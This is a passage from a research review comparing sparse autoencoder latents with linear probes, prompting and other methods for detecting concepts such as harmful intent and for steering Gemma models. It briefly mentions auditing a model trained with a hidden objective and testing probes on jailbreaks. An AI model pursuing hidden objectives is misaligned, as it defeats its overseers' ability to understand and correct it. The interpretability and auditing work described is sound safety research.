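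An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data. Single latents could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar prompts but did distinctly worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

The dictionary's training data explained part of the gap. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without the model's replies. Further training on real chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original activation had an AUC only 0.002 lower on similar prompts, but 0.048 lower on the new data. The reconstruction had therefore lost information the probe needed to generalise.

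### Tests on 113 datasets

Harmful intent might just be a concept poorly suited to latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested many more concepts, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks that ranged from whether an athlete plays basketball to whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

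To build a probe from latents, they encoded the activation at the last token of each prompt and found the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They then trained a logistic regression on 16 or 128 of these latents. They compared these probes with methods applied to the original activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

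Comparing the best of many latent probes with a single baseline would favour the latents by chance. The researchers therefore tried every available method on each task, kept the one that did best on validation data, and checked whether including latent probes among the options improved results on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, a latent probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly when latent probes were included.

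The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour latents:

- They reduced the training data to as few as two examples.
- They made one class much rarer than the other.
- They gave up to half the training examples the wrong label.
- They changed the test data, for instance by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

Latents gave no consistent advantage in any of these settings. The results for very small training sets are the closest to Anthropic's few-example comparison, but they do not contradict it, because Kantamneni and colleagues measured detection, not steering, and chose latents automatically. Anthropic's researchers could read what a latent responds to before using it, which gave them information that the few examples did not contain.

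The choice of baseline also matters. Anthropic had reported in 2024 that latents slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting misuse related to biology. That study took each latent's maximum activity over the whole prompt, and for the baseline it took the maximum of each coordinate of the activation. Single coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, so this is a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues replaced it with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

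$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{q}}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{x}_s\cdot\mathbf{q}}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the learned vector $\mathbf{q}$ sets the weight of each token, and the learned vector $\mathbf{v}$ detects the concept. The share of datasets on which latents won depended on what each side could use:

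| Latent probe | Baseline | Latents win |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and attention | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent gain from using the whole prompt thus arose because the baseline lacked the same information. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, describes the results as substantially more negative than those its authors had shared a few months earlier.

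### Why a supervised probe can win

A probe trained on a model's activations is fitted to a single concept and can use any direction in them. A dictionary has a fixed set of directions, learned to reconstruct activations from all kinds of text. If none of those directions matches the concept, a probe trained on the latents has to combine other latents to represent it.

Suppose a concept's direction is an equal mixture of 20 orthogonal latent directions. The closest direction that uses only $k$ of them has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{k/20}$ to the concept's direction. This is 0.22 for one latent, 0.5 for five and 1 for all 20. A probe that uses one latent is easy to interpret, but it would detect this concept badly.

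The dictionary may also have split the concept among narrower latents, absorbed part of it into more specific latents, or missed it altogether. On artificial data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

A latent that seems exactly right can still be too narrow. One Gemma latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it never fired on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Sonnet worked across languages, but this example shows that not every latent does. Removing seemingly irrelevant latents from the "living room" probe raised its AUC on the French sentences only slightly, so accidental patterns were not the main problem.

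When latents do worse than a probe, that is only weak evidence that they fail to match the model's features. Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts Gemma uses. If so, even a perfect dictionary could not describe it with only a few latents. They are no longer sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise think that a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. The tests measure whether current dictionaries are useful for classification, which is a narrower question than whether their latents are real.

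### Steering with 500 concepts at each layer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detection and steering on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without, all generated by language models.

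For steering, each method had to make Gemma include a concept while following an unrelated instruction. A language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. If the ratings are $a$, $b$ and $c$, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/a+1/b+1/c}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give an overall score of 1.2, and a single rating of zero makes the overall score zero. An answer that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the instruction therefore scores zero. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths and used a separate set of instructions to choose the best one for each concept.

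| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

LoRA is an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, a method that learns one direction for both detection and steering.

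Most of the latents' deficit in detection came from their descriptions. Picking each latent with the labelled examples instead of its description raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary usually contained a good detector, but it wasn't the latent whose description matched the concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automated descriptions tend to focus on single tokens and miss abstract concepts. However, counting words scored 0.914, so many of the concepts were easy to detect from vocabulary alone.

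The linear probe was among the best at detection but steered worse than the latents. One possible reason is that a probe learns to cancel noise. Suppose a concept raises the first coordinate of an activation by 1, and the same random noise is added to both coordinates. A probe along $(1,-1)$ cancels the noise and detects the concept perfectly, but steering along that direction also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept does not change. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept points along $(1,0)$, which is the change the concept makes.

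The difference of averages beat the latents here, but it usually lost in Anthropic's comparison. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues had 72 examples of each kind instead of one or two, and they sampled concepts from a list rather than starting with latents that already worked. Anthropic showed an advantage for well-chosen latents when examples are very scarce.

More recent work suggests that AxBench underestimated the dictionaries. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) select and label latents with a supervised procedure and report steering close to the benchmark's LoRA result, which they call a partial rebuttal. Because their method uses supervision, the result supports the usefulness of the latents' directions but doesn't show that a researcher can steer reliably by reading automated descriptions. Prompting still had the highest score in the original benchmark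 by a wide margin.

### Whether better reconstruction helps

The tests so far compare dictionaries with other methods. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, mainly compared dictionaries with one another, to find out whether the improvements in SAE training since 2023 had practical benefits. They trained over 200 SAEs by seven methods on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, and measured them in eight ways. Besides reconstruction and automated interpretability, these included several tests of control:

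- In one test, a classifier for people's professions has also learned to rely on gender. Researchers switch off a few latents related to gender and check whether the classifier improves.
- Another test changes latents so that the model places Paris in Japan. It should still say that people in Paris speak French.
- A third uses latents to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons while preserving other knowledge.

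Better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed activations best. Matryoshka SAEs were worse at reconstruction but, at commonly used levels of sparsity, did best on five of the eight measures, mostly those that test how well latents detect and separate concepts. The original ReLU design was worst at reconstruction but best at detecting concepts with a single latent when more than 200 latents were active.

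Larger dictionaries generally reconstructed activations better and had higher automated interpretability scores. But for most methods, they were worse at removing the influence of gender when a fixed number of latents was switched off. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting or absorption is the cause, since switching off 20 latents may leave the rest of the concept in place. Matryoshka dictionaries generally improved with size on this test. Their advantage did not appear in Pythia 160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographic groups poorly.

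The number of active latents also has no single best value. A range of 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise, but concepts were sometimes separated best with more than 400, even though dictionaries with that many active latents are usually harder to interpret.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran their own classification tasks on dictionaries from eight successive SAE designs. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Much of the progress measured by reconstruction error has therefore not carried over to these uses. Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest exception. They were designed to fix a known fault rather than to reduce reconstruction error.

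A dictionary with a good SAEBench score may not be the best tool for the task, because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, other methods outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. For example, in the experiment that inspired the gender test, deleting gendered words from the text worked well. The scores may also not reliably reflect a dictionary's quality, so *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* checks six of the measures against artificial data with known features.

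### Finding what nobody was looking for

A supervised probe requires someone to name the concept and collect examples of it. A dictionary does not, which Templeton and colleagues consider its main advantage. For example, they would not have predicted the internal-conflict latent before they saw it fire.

Researchers studying a model trained on the board game Othello first used probes to look for directions that represent whether a square holds a black or a white piece, and found no linear representation of colour. The model represented whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The researchers had probed for the wrong concept, and a dictionary would not have required them to choose one in advance.

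While preparing their test of harmful intent, Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts seemed to fire on question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. The linear probe outperformed the dictionary method in the comparison, but without the dictionary it might have learned these accidental patterns and generalised less well.

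Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of human and AI-written text. One latent distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Another latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset labelled as grammatical. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them.

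In both cases, however, an ordinary probe could have led to the same discovery. When the researchers ran their logistic regression for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. A probe for grammar also identified many of the mislabelled sentences. Latents are still more convenient, because websites such as Neuronpedia already provide descriptions and example texts for them. Latents can also reveal several separate patterns in a dataset, while a probe combines everything it learns into one direction.

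Searching for latents by their descriptions can miss relevant ones, because the descriptions can be misleading. One latent detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search for "Italy" would have missed it.

The same questions arise in auditing, where investigators look for problems in a model without knowing what they are. Smith and colleagues are especially hopeful about using latents to investigate unexplained behaviour, and cite a 2025 study in which Marks and colleagues audited a model with a hidden objective. But semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was also a good baseline in that audit. A successful audit with latents shows that they can help, but investigators have to compare them with simpler tools to learn whether they were needed.

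Google DeepMind's team concluded from its own and similar results that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, so it gave them a lower priority. For Gemma Scope 2, it still trained the chat models' dictionaries on chat data, a change that had closed about half the gap in detecting harmful requests.
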